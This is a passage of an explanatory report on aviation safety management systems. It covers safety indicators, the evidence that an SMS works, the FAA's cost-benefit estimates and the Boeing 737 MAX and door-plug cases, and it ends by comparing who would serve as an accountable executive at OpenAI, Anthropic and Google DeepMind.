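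Audits can reveal problems that neither recordings nor reports show. An auditor in the cockpit can see whether the crew discussed the approach beforehand and whether the first officer felt able to tell the captain that they were flying too fast. But auditors see only a few flights, and crews may be more careful when watched.

No source is enough on its own. If the recordings show 100 unstable approaches in a month but pilots reported only five, the airline should use the recordings for the rate and the reports for possible causes. It should also ask why so few were reported. The crews may not have noticed they were outside the limits, or they may have been afraid to say so.

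### Protecting people who report

Pilots will probably stop reporting their own mistakes if their employer or the regulator uses the reports to punish them, so Annex 19 requires states to protect safety data by law. Some of these protections were only guidance until the second edition made them standards and recommended practices.

ICAO requires states to protect data collected through voluntary reporting systems and recommends the same for mandatory ones. Unless an exception applies, states must ensure that nobody uses protected data in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees or organisations. They must also keep the data from the public and allow their use only for maintaining or improving safety. States with freedom-of-information laws must exempt voluntarily supplied safety data from those laws.

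A court or other competent authority can make an exception in any of these circumstances:

- The facts reasonably indicate gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime.
- Justice requires the release of the data, and the benefits outweigh the likely harm to future reporting.
- Safety requires the release of the data, and the benefits outweigh the same harm.

Even then, states must impose safeguards on any use of the data in legal proceedings. A judge might, for example, examine the data in private or order names removed.

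Suppose a captain reports that she continued an unstable approach because she had too little fuel to try again. Under these principles, the regulator could not normally use her report to fine her. It could still use the report to warn other airlines about their fuel planning, because Annex 19 expressly allows states to take preventive and corrective action. If the facts suggested she had hurried the approach to win a bet with another crew, the exception for wilful misconduct might apply.

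In the United States, Part 5 requires a reporting system that employees can use "without concern of reprisal". Section 13.401 of Title 14 bars the FAA from using data from flight data programmes it has approved in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. An airline's documents may still be disclosed in a civil lawsuit.

Legal protection can also keep safety data from the families of crash victims, who may want to know what an airline's pilots had reported before the accident, and from journalists who want to compare airlines. ICAO accepts that states must balance protection against the administration of justice. The case for secrecy is strongest where the data would not otherwise exist, as with a pilot's account of her own mistake. It is weaker for flight recordings, which the equipment captures whether or not the pilot agrees, although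 pilots who expected punishment might oppose the monitoring programme.

### From an alert to the executive's review

November's rate of 20.8 corresponds to 104 unstable approaches. Suppose the analyst finds that 60 of them happened at one airport. Pilots report that controllers there have begun keeping arriving aircraft higher for longer to reduce noise, so crews have to descend steeply at the end. This is a new hazard, so the airline notifies the air traffic service, which could change the procedure, and assesses the risk to its own flights. In the meantime, the chief pilot tells crews to slow down earlier and to go around if they are still too fast at 1,000 feet.

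The safety manager takes all this to the quarterly review with the accountable executive. The year's average was also 16.65 against a target of 12, which shows a wider problem. If the new procedure at one airport began only in November, it cannot explain the alerts in June and September. The executive might pay for more simulator sessions, or ask why the planned training did not work. ICAO describes a similar decision for a state that wants to halve its runway excursions in three years. If the rate falls at first but starts to rise after a year, the state could move money and staff to runway safety from an area that is easily meeting its objective.

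Part 5 does not specify which figures the executive must see, so a safety manager could prepare a review containing only good news. A careful executive would ask to see every indicator that caused an alert, including alerts the staff consider false alarms. The executive should also ask whether any definitions have changed since the last review and whether any data are missing. If recorders failed on a tenth of the fleet, for example, the number of recorded unstable approaches would fall, and the rate would look better if the analyst still divided by all approaches.

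### Managing the number instead of the risk

A common objection to indicators is that people start to manage the number instead of the risk. An airline that wanted to get below 12 could allow 15 extra knots instead of 10, or move its check from 1,000 feet down to 500, and the rate would probably fall without any pilot flying differently. In its *Safety Management Manual*, ICAO accepts that targets change behaviour, especially when managers' pay depends on them, and advises organisations to consider what unintended behaviour a target might encourage. It also warns that scoring safety culture can lead an organisation to chase the "right" score instead of improving the culture. The usual safeguards are to fix the definition in advance, record every change to it, and have somebody outside the department check a sample of the raw data. The airline can also pair the indicator with another that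 is harder to improve in the same way, such as the rate of landings far beyond the normal touchdown point. Keeping bonuses separate from any single indicator would reduce the temptation to manipulate it, but would also give managers less reason to improve it. These safeguards work only if the people who check the number do not also benefit from a good one.

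## Is there evidence that safety management systems make flying safer?

Companies with an SMS often have fewer accidents, but most of the evidence comes from industries other than aviation and concerns injuries to workers. The evidence that an SMS prevents aircraft accidents is much weaker. Regulators have relied mainly on the reasoning behind the system and on investigations of cases where a better-organised company might have caught the problem.

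### What researchers have measured

Thomas (2012), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems*, searched seven databases of journal articles for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates transport accidents. He screened 2,009 articles and kept 37 that used quantitative data to test whether an SMS, or part of one, affected safety. Of these, 23 dealt with ordinary workplace injuries and only 14 with rare disasters such as air crashes or chemical explosions. Nine of those 14 were about hazardous plants.

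Only three of the 37 studies were about aviation, and none tested whether an SMS reduced aircraft accidents. Two were surveys, one about maintenance errors in Australia and the other about how the parts of an airline's SMS influence one another. The third study was about worker safety.

Of the 37 studies, 18 relied entirely on what people reported about their own workplaces. In such a study, a safety manager might rate both the company's safety effort and its results. A manager who is generous about one will probably be generous about the other, so the two ratings can rise together even if the effort achieves nothing.

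The other 19 used objective measures, such as injury rates or observed behaviour. Fifteen of them covered worker safety, and most found some benefit. In two, from manufacturing and the chemical industry, companies with a certified SMS had significantly lower accident rates. But well-run companies may have fewer accidents anyway and be more likely to seek certification, so the certified system may not be the cause. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but Thomas found only one, at 15 manufacturing sites in the United States. The sites' safety programmes improved, but the trial did not report whether fewer people got hurt.

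Only four of the objective studies dealt with disasters, and their results were mixed. In one, researchers scored the SMSs of hazardous plants in Europe with a standard audit and found that the scores did not predict leaks or injuries. In another, offshore oil and gas installations in the United Kingdom had lower accident rates where managers were more committed to safety.

Thomas concludes that an SMS "does appear to reduce accidents" in high-risk industries, but accepts that even the latest research cannot adequately establish whether it works. For aviation, his evidence better supports the second, more cautious statement. In *SMS Under the Microscope*, a Flight Safety Foundation article on Thomas's review, Darby (2013) asked whether the industry had "oversold" the idea.

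Thomas also discusses the argument that some precautions need no experiment, since nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. An airline that wants to avoid repeating an accident obviously has to find out what caused it. This argument is good support for investigating incidents but weaker support for the whole system, because the value of many other parts is less obvious. Thomas worries that companies keep adding parts without removing any, which could spread a limited safety budget too thinly.

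More recent work has not settled the question. *The Relationship Between the Improvement of the Safety Management System (SMS)*, which uses 40 years of accident data, reports that accident rates fell dramatically after a safety management manual was published in 2010. It does measure accidents, but the manual's publication date is a poor indicator of when airlines changed their practices. American airlines, for example, did not all have an SMS until 2018. Savenkovs and Ērgle (2025), in *A scientific examination of fleet air international's management system*, studied one airline's audit results and one month of its internal event reports. Such a study can show whether the airline's system was running, but one month at one airline is far too little to show an effect on accidents.

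### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Flying was becoming safer long before anyone required an SMS. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, says in its explanation of the system, *Background*, that the rate of aircraft losses fell continuously from the end of the Second World War, largely because of better technology, before levelling off. In the United States, the accident rate of commercial airlines fell substantially in the decade before the FAA published *Safety Management Systems for Part 121 Certificate Holders* (2010), the proposal that led to Part 5. The FAA attributed this fall to regulation, its own oversight and voluntary safety programmes. Anyone who simply compared accident rates before and after Part 5 would therefore credit the SMS with a trend that began without it.

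Comparing airlines with one another is also hard. The FAA began a voluntary SMS trial in 2007, and the airlines that joined were probably more interested in safety than those that did not. Once every large American airline had an SMS, there were no similar American airlines without one to compare them with.

Many airlines had also adopted parts of an SMS before they had to. When the FAA issued the 2015 rule, 59 of the 90 large airlines already ran a reporting programme for at least one group of employees, such as pilots. A study that treated 2015 as the starting point would miss any benefit those programmes had already produced.

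Even a perfect comparison would leave the cause of any improvement uncertain. An SMS prevents an accident only if it leads the airline to do something, such as retrain its pilots or change a procedure. Aiken and Brumbaugh, in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation* (2023), point out that the effect of the system is difficult to separate from the effect of those measures. If an airline buys a warning device after its analysts notice a problem, the SMS deserves some credit, but another airline might have bought the same device because the manufacturer recommended it.

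The extension of Part 5 to charter operators could allow a better study. There are far more charter accidents than crashes of large airliners, and charter operators are adopting the system at different times before the 2027 deadline. Operators choose whether to adopt it early, so a researcher would need to compare each operator's record with its own past as well as with other operators' records.

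### How the FAA estimated the benefits

The FAA had to weigh the costs and benefits of requiring safety management systems without a measurement of their effect on safety, so it estimated the benefits from past accidents. Its estimates varied greatly between rules.

| FAA document | Accidents that an SMS might have mitigated | Estimated benefits | Estimated costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 proposal | 172 at large airlines | $1,143.1 million | $710.8 million |
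| 2015 rule | 123 at large airlines | $205.0 million to $472.3 million over ten years | $224.3 million over ten years |
| 2024 rule | 39 at charter and air tour operators, and several involving design or production | No figure | $47.4 million a year |

The Aviation Suppliers Association commented on the 2010 proposal in *Safety Management Systems for Part 121 Certificate Holders* (2011). It objected that the FAA had assumed an SMS would prevent all 172 accidents, and that the FAA expected as many accidents in the next decade as in the last, although the number was falling. The association had an interest in a weaker rule, because it represents distributors of aircraft parts and expected airlines to pass some of the work on to its members, but its objections were reasonable.

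For the final rule, the FAA shortened the list to 123 accidents and estimated the probability that an SMS would have prevented each one. Aiken and Brumbaugh explain that FAA experts read the accident reports and chose the probabilities by judgement. For most accidents, the experts chose 20%. The FAA then multiplied each probability by the cost of the deaths, injuries and damage.

For example, the 2010 proposal included the crash of Air Midwest flight 5481, which killed 21 people just after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, in January 2003. Mechanics at an outside maintenance facility had wrongly set the controls that raise and lower the aircraft's nose. The FAA argued that an SMS would have made the airline examine the risk of using a facility that lacked FAA certification. The 2015 rule valued each avoided death at $8.9 million. If the experts gave this accident the usual 20%, the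 deaths alone would add 0.2 × 21 × $8.9 million, or about $37 million, to the estimated benefits.

The result depends heavily on that 20%. At 10%, the benefits from avoided accidents would halve, and the rule's total benefits would probably barely cover its costs, if at all. The experts also chose the 20% figure with hindsight.

The FAA counted the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 in support of four rules, including the SMS rule, with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 5%. The experts kept the total below 100% so that the FAA would not count the same deaths twice. This was sensible, but it means that the estimated benefit of an SMS depended partly on how much of each accident the FAA had assigned to other rules.

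The FAA also left out what airlines would spend on fixing the hazards they found, although the benefits depended on those fixes. Discounted at 7% a year, the 2015 rule's benefits were between $104.9 million and $241.9 million, and its costs were $135.1 million. The low estimate of benefits was less than the costs even before any spending on repairs or training, and the high estimate would also fall short if the fixes cost more than about $107 million.

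In 2024, the FAA put no figure on the benefits and again left out the cost of fixing hazards. It offered what it called "anecdotal evidence" from members of its voluntary programme. One said that its managers now acted on new low-risk problems within 90 days and on high-risk ones within hours. Another reported a substantial drop in its main categories of risk. These reports are encouraging, but they come from volunteers, and neither includes a measured fall in accidents. Leaving out a figure for the benefits was probably more honest than choosing another percentage by judgement, but without one, Congress and the operators cannot check whether $47.4 million a year is good value.

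### How regulators judge an SMS

Since accidents are too rare to show quickly whether an airline's SMS works, regulators inspect the system itself. Many use a tool from the Safety Management International Collaboration Group, a body of aviation regulators. Inspectors grade each element of an SMS at one of four levels. For a confidential reporting system, the levels might mean the following:

- **Present:** the airline's manual describes the reporting system.
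- **Suitable:** the system fits the airline, so that crews based abroad can use it too.
- **Operating:** employees send in reports, and somebody analyses them.
- **Effective:** the reports lead to changes that reduce risk.

An inspector can check the first two levels largely from documents. The last requires her to trace individual reports to changes in the cockpit or hangar and decide whether those changes made a difference. That takes more time and expertise, and two inspectors may disagree. Similarly, an expert witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that an SMS depends on a mature safety culture, in which people do more than the rules require. The testimony, available on openparliament.ca, refers to railways.

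Canada is an example of a regulator concentrating on airlines' safety management systems (SMS) and neglecting their operations. It began requiring an SMS at its large airlines in 2005, a decade before the United States. In 2012, Canada's Auditor General reported that Transport Canada had completed only about two-thirds of its planned inspections in the 2010–11 financial year.

In August 2013, an engine caught fire on a Buffalo Airways DC-3 just after takeoff from Yellowknife. The aircraft was over its maximum weight and could not stay in the air, but all 24 people on board survived. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that the airline's SMS had failed to identify and correct unsafe practices. It also criticised Transport Canada for focusing almost entirely on SMS processes rather than checking whether the airline followed the regulations. An inspector who compared a few flights'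 actual weights with the paperwork might have found the problem. In 2016, the board still recommended requiring an SMS at every commercial operator, together with better oversight.

A 2020 audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general found similar weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Southwest Airlines. Southwest had flown more than 150,000 flights on second-hand aircraft without confirming that the aircraft met US standards. The FAA let the flights continue because it accepted the airline's argument that the risk was low. When overseeing Southwest's SMS, FAA inspectors did not evaluate the airline's risk assessments or safety culture, and the FAA had not given them guidance on how to do so. Southwest disputed the inspector general's conclusions. If the auditors were right, the FAA tolerated a possible breach of the rules because of the airline's SMS, even though compliance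 is supposed to be the foundation of an SMS.

Investigators and auditors tend to look at companies where something has gone wrong, so these cases cannot show how often an SMS fails. The ATSB's *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, which is under way, may soon give a broader picture in Australia. It will document common deficiencies in airlines' systems, after several recent investigations found significant problems, but it is not designed to measure how many accidents an SMS prevents.

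### Evidence for the executive and the indicators

An SMS could reduce accidents even if the accountable executive or the indicators contributed little, so each needs its own evidence. Thomas reports no test of whether naming one accountable executive prevents accidents. The closest evidence concerns managers' commitment to safety. Besides the British offshore study, several surveys linked commitment to safer work, but one from Taiwan found no direct effect. A chief executive may also hold the title of accountable executive without showing much commitment. The effect of naming an accountable executive is hard to study in the United States because Part 5 requires every large airline to have one.

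Thomas does not report a test of whether using safety performance indicators prevents aircraft accidents either. He does describe research on whether companies with few minor injuries also have few disasters. In 2008, Elliott and colleagues found only weak evidence of such a link across a range of American industries. Minor injuries and disasters often have different causes. For example, a chemical plant can prevent falls with better handrails and still have a corroded pipe that later explodes.

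This is a warning about choosing the wrong indicator, but other indicators can still be useful. An unstable approach is physically much more closely related to a runway excursion than a worker's fall is to an explosion, so it is more likely to be a useful precursor. But measuring even a good precursor prevents accidents only if somebody acts on the results. A study would have to follow both the indicator and the airline's response to learn whether measuring it had made flying safer.

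## What does Boeing show about an SMS at a company that designs the product?

An aircraft manufacturer is a closer comparison for an AI developer than an airline is. An airline that trains one crew badly endangers that crew's flights, but a manufacturer repeats each design decision in every aircraft of the same type, much as an AI developer gives every user the same model. A manufacturer sees little of its aircraft's daily operation. An AI developer may see more of its model's use if it runs the model on its own servers, or less if it publishes the model for others to run.

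The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX came from a design flaw that every MAX shared. The panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024 was missing four bolts because of a factory mistake on that aircraft. A flaw in an AI model is more like the design flaw, because copying software rarely introduces new faults. But the blowout is better evidence about Boeing's SMS, which was still being developed when the crashes happened.

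### Two crashes from one design

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had added MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time, so that the MAX would handle like older 737s. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft, but it did not explain the software in the pilots' manuals. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide.

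The FAA invited specialists from nine foreign aviation authorities and NASA to examine how it had approved the aircraft's flight controls. This group, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Separate groups of officials received fragments of information about MCAS, and the FAA knew too little to assess it independently.

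Boeing employees did much of the FAA's approval work. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a company's staff approve designs and inspect aircraft on the agency's behalf. These employees must act independently of the company, but the company pays them and decides their promotions. The review reported signs of undue pressure on some of them.

### What Boeing promised and what Congress required

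When the FAA asked manufacturers about SMSs in 2009, Boeing replied that it already had mature safety processes, that the benefits were "expected to be small" and that companies should adopt an SMS voluntarily. In December 2015, it agreed to implement one as part of a settlement over 13 FAA investigations into alleged quality and certification lapses. That was almost three years before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, although much of the design work on the MAX came before the settlement.

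After the crashes, Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee and moved all the company's engineers under the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. In 2021, Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. Because this officer reports to the chief engineer, they would be unlikely to pass Part 5's four tests for an accountable executive. The Air Current describes a comprehensive SMS, announced in September 2019, as the centrepiece of these changes. The FAA accepted the SMS in December 2020, and Boeing began operating it in June 2021.

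Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in the same month that the FAA accepted Boeing's SMS. Section 102 required the FAA to write an SMS rule for manufacturers that included a code of ethics. Section 103 required an outside panel to review safety management at companies with an ODA for large aircraft, which in practice meant Boeing. The FAA did not issue the SMS rule until April 2024, and Boeing has until May 2027 to comply. Its SMS was therefore still voluntary when the panel examined it and when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory.

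### What the expert panel found

The panel began work in March 2023 and published its findings on 26 February 2024, seven weeks after the Alaska Airlines accident, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. They found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture, the main point of Koenig's (2024) news report. The evidence is limited because the panel concentrated on staff who did work for the FAA, not on the production line, and because Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the interviewees beforehand.

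Several findings concern executives and reporting lines. Managers who decided employees' pay and discipline might also investigate safety reports from their own chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to report. To protect the independence of engineers who did FAA work, Boeing had given them new supervisors, but some said they still answered to their old ones. Pilots had no guaranteed way to raise concerns with the most senior decision-makers, and some thought that being heard depended on who the executives were.

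Boeing also had detailed procedures for applying its SMS to product safety, but none for working out which business decisions might affect safety. Without procedures of that second kind, the people who assess risk might never hear about a decision such as a round of redundancies.

The panel also looked at executives' pay. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022, or roughly $43,000 of a $1 million bonus. A share that small gives an executive little reason either to manipulate the safety score or to improve it. Executives had to complete SMS training to receive their long-term awards.

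The panel also found problems with how Boeing measured safety. Boeing tracked its safety goals on a dashboard of indicators, but few employees knew about it, and some managers did not. The panel could not distinguish the SMS measures from the older ones Boeing had kept. Boeing counted how many employees completed SMS training but did not measure whether the training had made them competent. When the panel asked for figures showing whether Boeing's reforms of its FAA work had succeeded, Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring them.

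Boeing responded that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up, but that there was "more work to do". In April 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee heard a call for "a real SMS with teeth". By the end of May, Boeing had accepted all the panel's recommendations, according to Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA (quoted in Fortune, 2024). In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA also agreed with all 53 recommendations, seven of which were for the FAA alone. One of the seven followed complaints that FAA managers had overruled their own staff, without consulting them, in agreements with Boeing.

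### Four missing bolts

A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where an airline does not need an exit. On 5 January 2024, the left door plug on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 blew out at about 14,800 feet, about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft, a three-month-old Boeing 737-9 (a version of the MAX), landed safely, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

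The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. According to its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), workers opened the plug in September 2023 to reach rivets that needed repair. They had to remove four bolts to open it. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection after the bolts were put back, but nobody created the record.

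Somebody closed the plug without the bolts the next day, when nobody from the door team was on duty, and investigators never learned who. The one worker who normally opened these plugs was on leave. An inspector then approved the area from the paperwork without looking at the aircraft, and other workers covered the plug with insulation and wall panels. WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols* reports that Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said Boeing had relied on a "single point of failure", a person filing a record.

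### What the NTSB said about the SMS and the FAA

Boeing had plenty of warning that its removal process did not work. It revised the instructions 11 times between 2013 and 2023, by which time they ran to more than 50 pages. Between 2018 and 2023, the process was involved in 16 compliance cases with the FAA, including one in which a wing panel had come off in flight. Boeing's internal audits also found repeated problems, and employees filed 35 reports about the process between January 2019 and April 2024. These problems were much more relevant to the accident than a count of workers' falls would have been. The FAA accepted all of Boeing's remedies, but the problems continued.

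The NTSB criticised how Boeing used its production metrics. Boeing monitored many of them but analysed one further only after it crossed a threshold, an approach the NTSB called "inherently reactive". When Boeing considered building aircraft faster, it assessed whether it would have enough parts and workers. A full safety assessment would also have covered what could go wrong on the aircraft.

The biggest omission was that Boeing did not formally assess the risk of having a less experienced workforce. It had lost experienced staff after the MAX crashes and during the pandemic, and from 2022 it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. According to the executive in charge, about half the employees on the 737 programme once had more than ten years' experience, but only 25% to 30% did by the time of the investigation. Boeing's head of quality told investigators that by early 2023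 experienced workers were reporting that their new colleagues needed more training.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's SMS was "an immature program" that lacked formal FAA oversight and had not proactively identified the risk. None of the 15 production line staff whom investigators asked could explain what an SMS was. Boeing told investigators it had been working towards full integration of the SMS on the production line in 2025. By the time of the final report, Boeing had revised the removal instructions, allowed only specially trained staff to start a removal, and required new members of the door team to perform each task ten times under supervision.

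The NTSB also listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as contributing to the accident. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton, but cited the removal instructions in none of them. The FAA usually destroyed its enforcement records after five years, which made an old, recurring problem harder to see. It had not audited Boeing's SMS. An FAA manager explained that the agency had no guidance for overseeing a voluntary programme, and the FAA adviser who had helped Boeing develop the SMS thought the company had done well.

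In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions about the FAA's audits and recommended regular evaluations of Boeing's SMS. The FAA replied that it had begun to strengthen its oversight and gave target dates for further action, the last in March 2028. After the NTSB presented its findings in June 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the previous administration and Boeing had taken "their eye off the ball", according to CBS News.

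The NTSB noted that senior leaders knew about the problems with training and removals. However, neither its 35 findings nor the panel's 27 address who had final authority over safety, money and staff, so Boeing's case is weak evidence for or against having a single accountable executive. The NTSB also could not determine whether pressure to meet deadlines had contributed. It planned to survey Boeing's safety culture, but a seven-week strike delayed the survey, and the NTSB then decided that the answers would no longer reflect conditions in 2023.

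### Six measures and a limit on production

After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month and demanded a plan to improve quality and safety. Boeing's leaders chose six measures from the many they already tracked, and worked with the FAA to focus them more on risk and less on output. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* and the NTSB define the six measures similarly.

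| Measure | What Boeing counts |
|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | Share of current staff who are proficient in core skills |
| Notice of escape rework | Hours spent in final assembly correcting faulty work by suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories |
| Supplier shortages | Shortages per day from the same suppliers and factories |
| Rework per aircraft | Hours of rework on each aircraft in final assembly |
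| Travelled work | Unfinished jobs that leave final assembly with the aircraft |
| Ticketing performance | Average number of escapes per ticketed item |

An escape is a product that passed the company's quality checks but does not match its approved design. "Ticketing" is industry slang for issuing an aircraft's airworthiness certificate. Each measure has criteria that trigger corrective action through the SMS, much like an alert level. Boeing also no longer moves aircraft along the production line with important jobs unfinished unless staff first assess the risk and plan how to control it.

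Five of the six measures count faulty, late or unfinished work, and the sixth tracks workers' skills. All of them could warn of a problem before anybody gets hurt, but they would not necessarily have prevented the Alaska Airlines accident. A low proficiency figure might have drawn attention to the door team, where the four less experienced members investigators interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for under two years. But the team had only 24 people, so a company-wide average would have hidden the problem. None of the measures counts missing removal records, and Boeing could not have counted this one because nobody knew it was missing. After the accident, the FAA ordered inspections of 171 similar aircraft, and mechanics found the bolts in place on every plug they checked.

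Supplier shortages should also be measured per aircraft rather than per day. If the number of shortages per aircraft stayed the same, raising production from 38 to 47 aircraft a month would increase daily shortages by about 24%, even though the suppliers were performing no worse.

Senior FAA officials planned to review the figures with Boeing every week. In May 2024, Whitaker said the FAA would keep the production limit and continue to approve each new MAX itself. Runway Girl Network (2025) reports that the FAA had promised not to allow an increase until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, describes a more mechanical arrangement, in which Boeing had to keep the six measures at acceptable levels for a set number of months before it could increase production.

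The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after its safety inspectors had extensively reviewed Boeing's production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that the agency gave a similar reason for supporting an increase to 47 in May 2026. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, put more weight on the indicators, calling them all "very positive" in Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026). The indicators mattered, but these statements do not show whether they were decisive or only supported the inspectors' judgement.

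The inspectors are an important check because Boeing has a strong reason to want good figures. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes faster production as crucial to paying down Boeing's debt, and the company's shares rose by as much as 3.7% after Ortberg's comments in May. A supervisor under pressure might underreport hours of rework or declare a new worker proficient too early, and an inspector on the factory floor has some chance of noticing.

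Boeing has raised output more slowly than the limit allowed. In September 2026, Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that Boeing was taking longer than expected to settle at 47 a month because wing production had lagged. In May, Ortberg had been cautious about going to 52, according to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*. By late October, CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reported that he was aiming to reach that rate in 2027. He has said that the Renton factory cannot build 57 a month under the current safety and quality processes, which is one reason Boeing is opening another production line elsewhere.

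### Did the SMS fail, or was it never properly in place?

The MAX crashes are poor evidence that an SMS fails, because Boeing was not following a complete SMS when it missed the problems with MCAS. Boeing had promised to implement one, but the FAA had not yet accepted it, and Part 5 did not cover manufacturers. Boeing can fairly be criticised for implementing it slowly after 2015.

The door plug is a harder case. Boeing's SMS had been operating for more than two years when the aircraft was in the factory, and the FAA had accepted it as meeting the intent of Part 5. In June 2023, three months before workers opened the plug, Boeing's staff used the SMS to begin a formal risk assessment of removals because the data showed recurring problems. They were also assessing training. They had finished neither assessment when the aircraft left the factory, and removals had continued under the old instructions.

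On balance, the evidence better fits an SMS that was only partly in place than one that was complete and failed. The panel found that Boeing had concentrated on risk management and, to some extent, safety policy, and had not fully implemented all four components. But the part it did use was too slow. Boeing could have introduced a temporary safeguard while the assessment continued, such as having an inspector look at every door plug before anybody covered it. A more mature SMS might have led it to do so, although NTSB member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems at the time could have caught such errors even if workers had properly documented the removal of this door plug.

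Blaming every accident on an immature SMS also risks making it impossible to show that an SMS doesn't work, because almost any SMS will look incomplete after an accident. J. Todd Inman, another NTSB member, observed that Boeing's SMS had been evolving for more than ten years. The May 2027 deadline for a working SMS should make immaturity harder to use as an excuse. If Boeing has a similar accident after that, and the FAA has already inspected its SMS and found it effective, the accident would be much stronger evidence against the system itself.

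## Who would be the accountable executive at an AI developer?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive would come closest to passing Part 5's four tests, much as at an airline. Google DeepMind is a harder case because its parent company controls its budget. But an accountable executive in aviation also has duties that someone outside the company can enforce, and AI laws so far place duties mostly on companies rather than on individual executives.

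### The four tests at three developers

Under Part 5, the accountable executive is the person with final authority over the operations that a certificate allows. AI developers have no such certificate, so the closest equivalent is authority over training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it. Internal use matters because an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can do damage before any customer has access to it.

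OpenAI's rules are the clearest. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 policy on severe risks, "the CEO or a person designated by them" makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and accept the remaining risk, and must provide the resources to carry out the policy. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or designee appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it.

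Letting the chief executive designate somebody else as the accountable executive is a weakness. If the head of research approved releases while the chief executive kept the budget, the person judging whether a model was safe enough might be unable to pay for better safeguards.

OpenAI may soon change these rules. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company's decisions about safeguards "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. The 2025 policy has the group review every release within its scope, so "may" could mean a smaller role for the group or just be loose wording in a blog post.

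Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. If both must agree, the officer has a veto that an airline's safety manager lacks, but Part 5 would still require a single accountable executive.

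Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has authority over operations and staff. On 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model, the first main stage of building it, in January instead of November. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, he was also moving dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. An accountable executive should be able to make this kind of decision.

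Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has much the same technical content as its rivals' policies, including capability thresholds (the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards), according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It leaves approval to an appropriate governance body, and the February 2025 edition gave three internal councils as examples. An accountable executive, however, is a single person. Google DeepMind's chief executive runs the laboratory, but its parent company, Alphabet, controls the money. An airline has the same problem when its parent company sets its budget each year.

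These policies contain little about ordinary budgets and hiring, so the entries on money and staff below are based mainly on the powers a chief executive or parent company usually has.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final deployment decision? | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
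| Who controls the money? | Chief executive | Chief executive, while the officer oversees whether safety work has enough | Alphabet |
| Who controls the staff? | Chief executive | Chief executive | Google DeepMind's chief executive, within Alphabet's budget |
| Who answers for safety performance? | Chief executive or designee accepts the remaining risk | The officer for carrying out the policy, and both for decisions about risk | No single named person |
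| Who receives safety reports? | Safety Advisory Group, then the chief executive or designee | Chief executive and officer, then the board and a trust | Internal councils |
| Who can overrule the decision? | The board | The board, and in some cases the trust must also approve | Alphabet's management and board |

### Advising and answering

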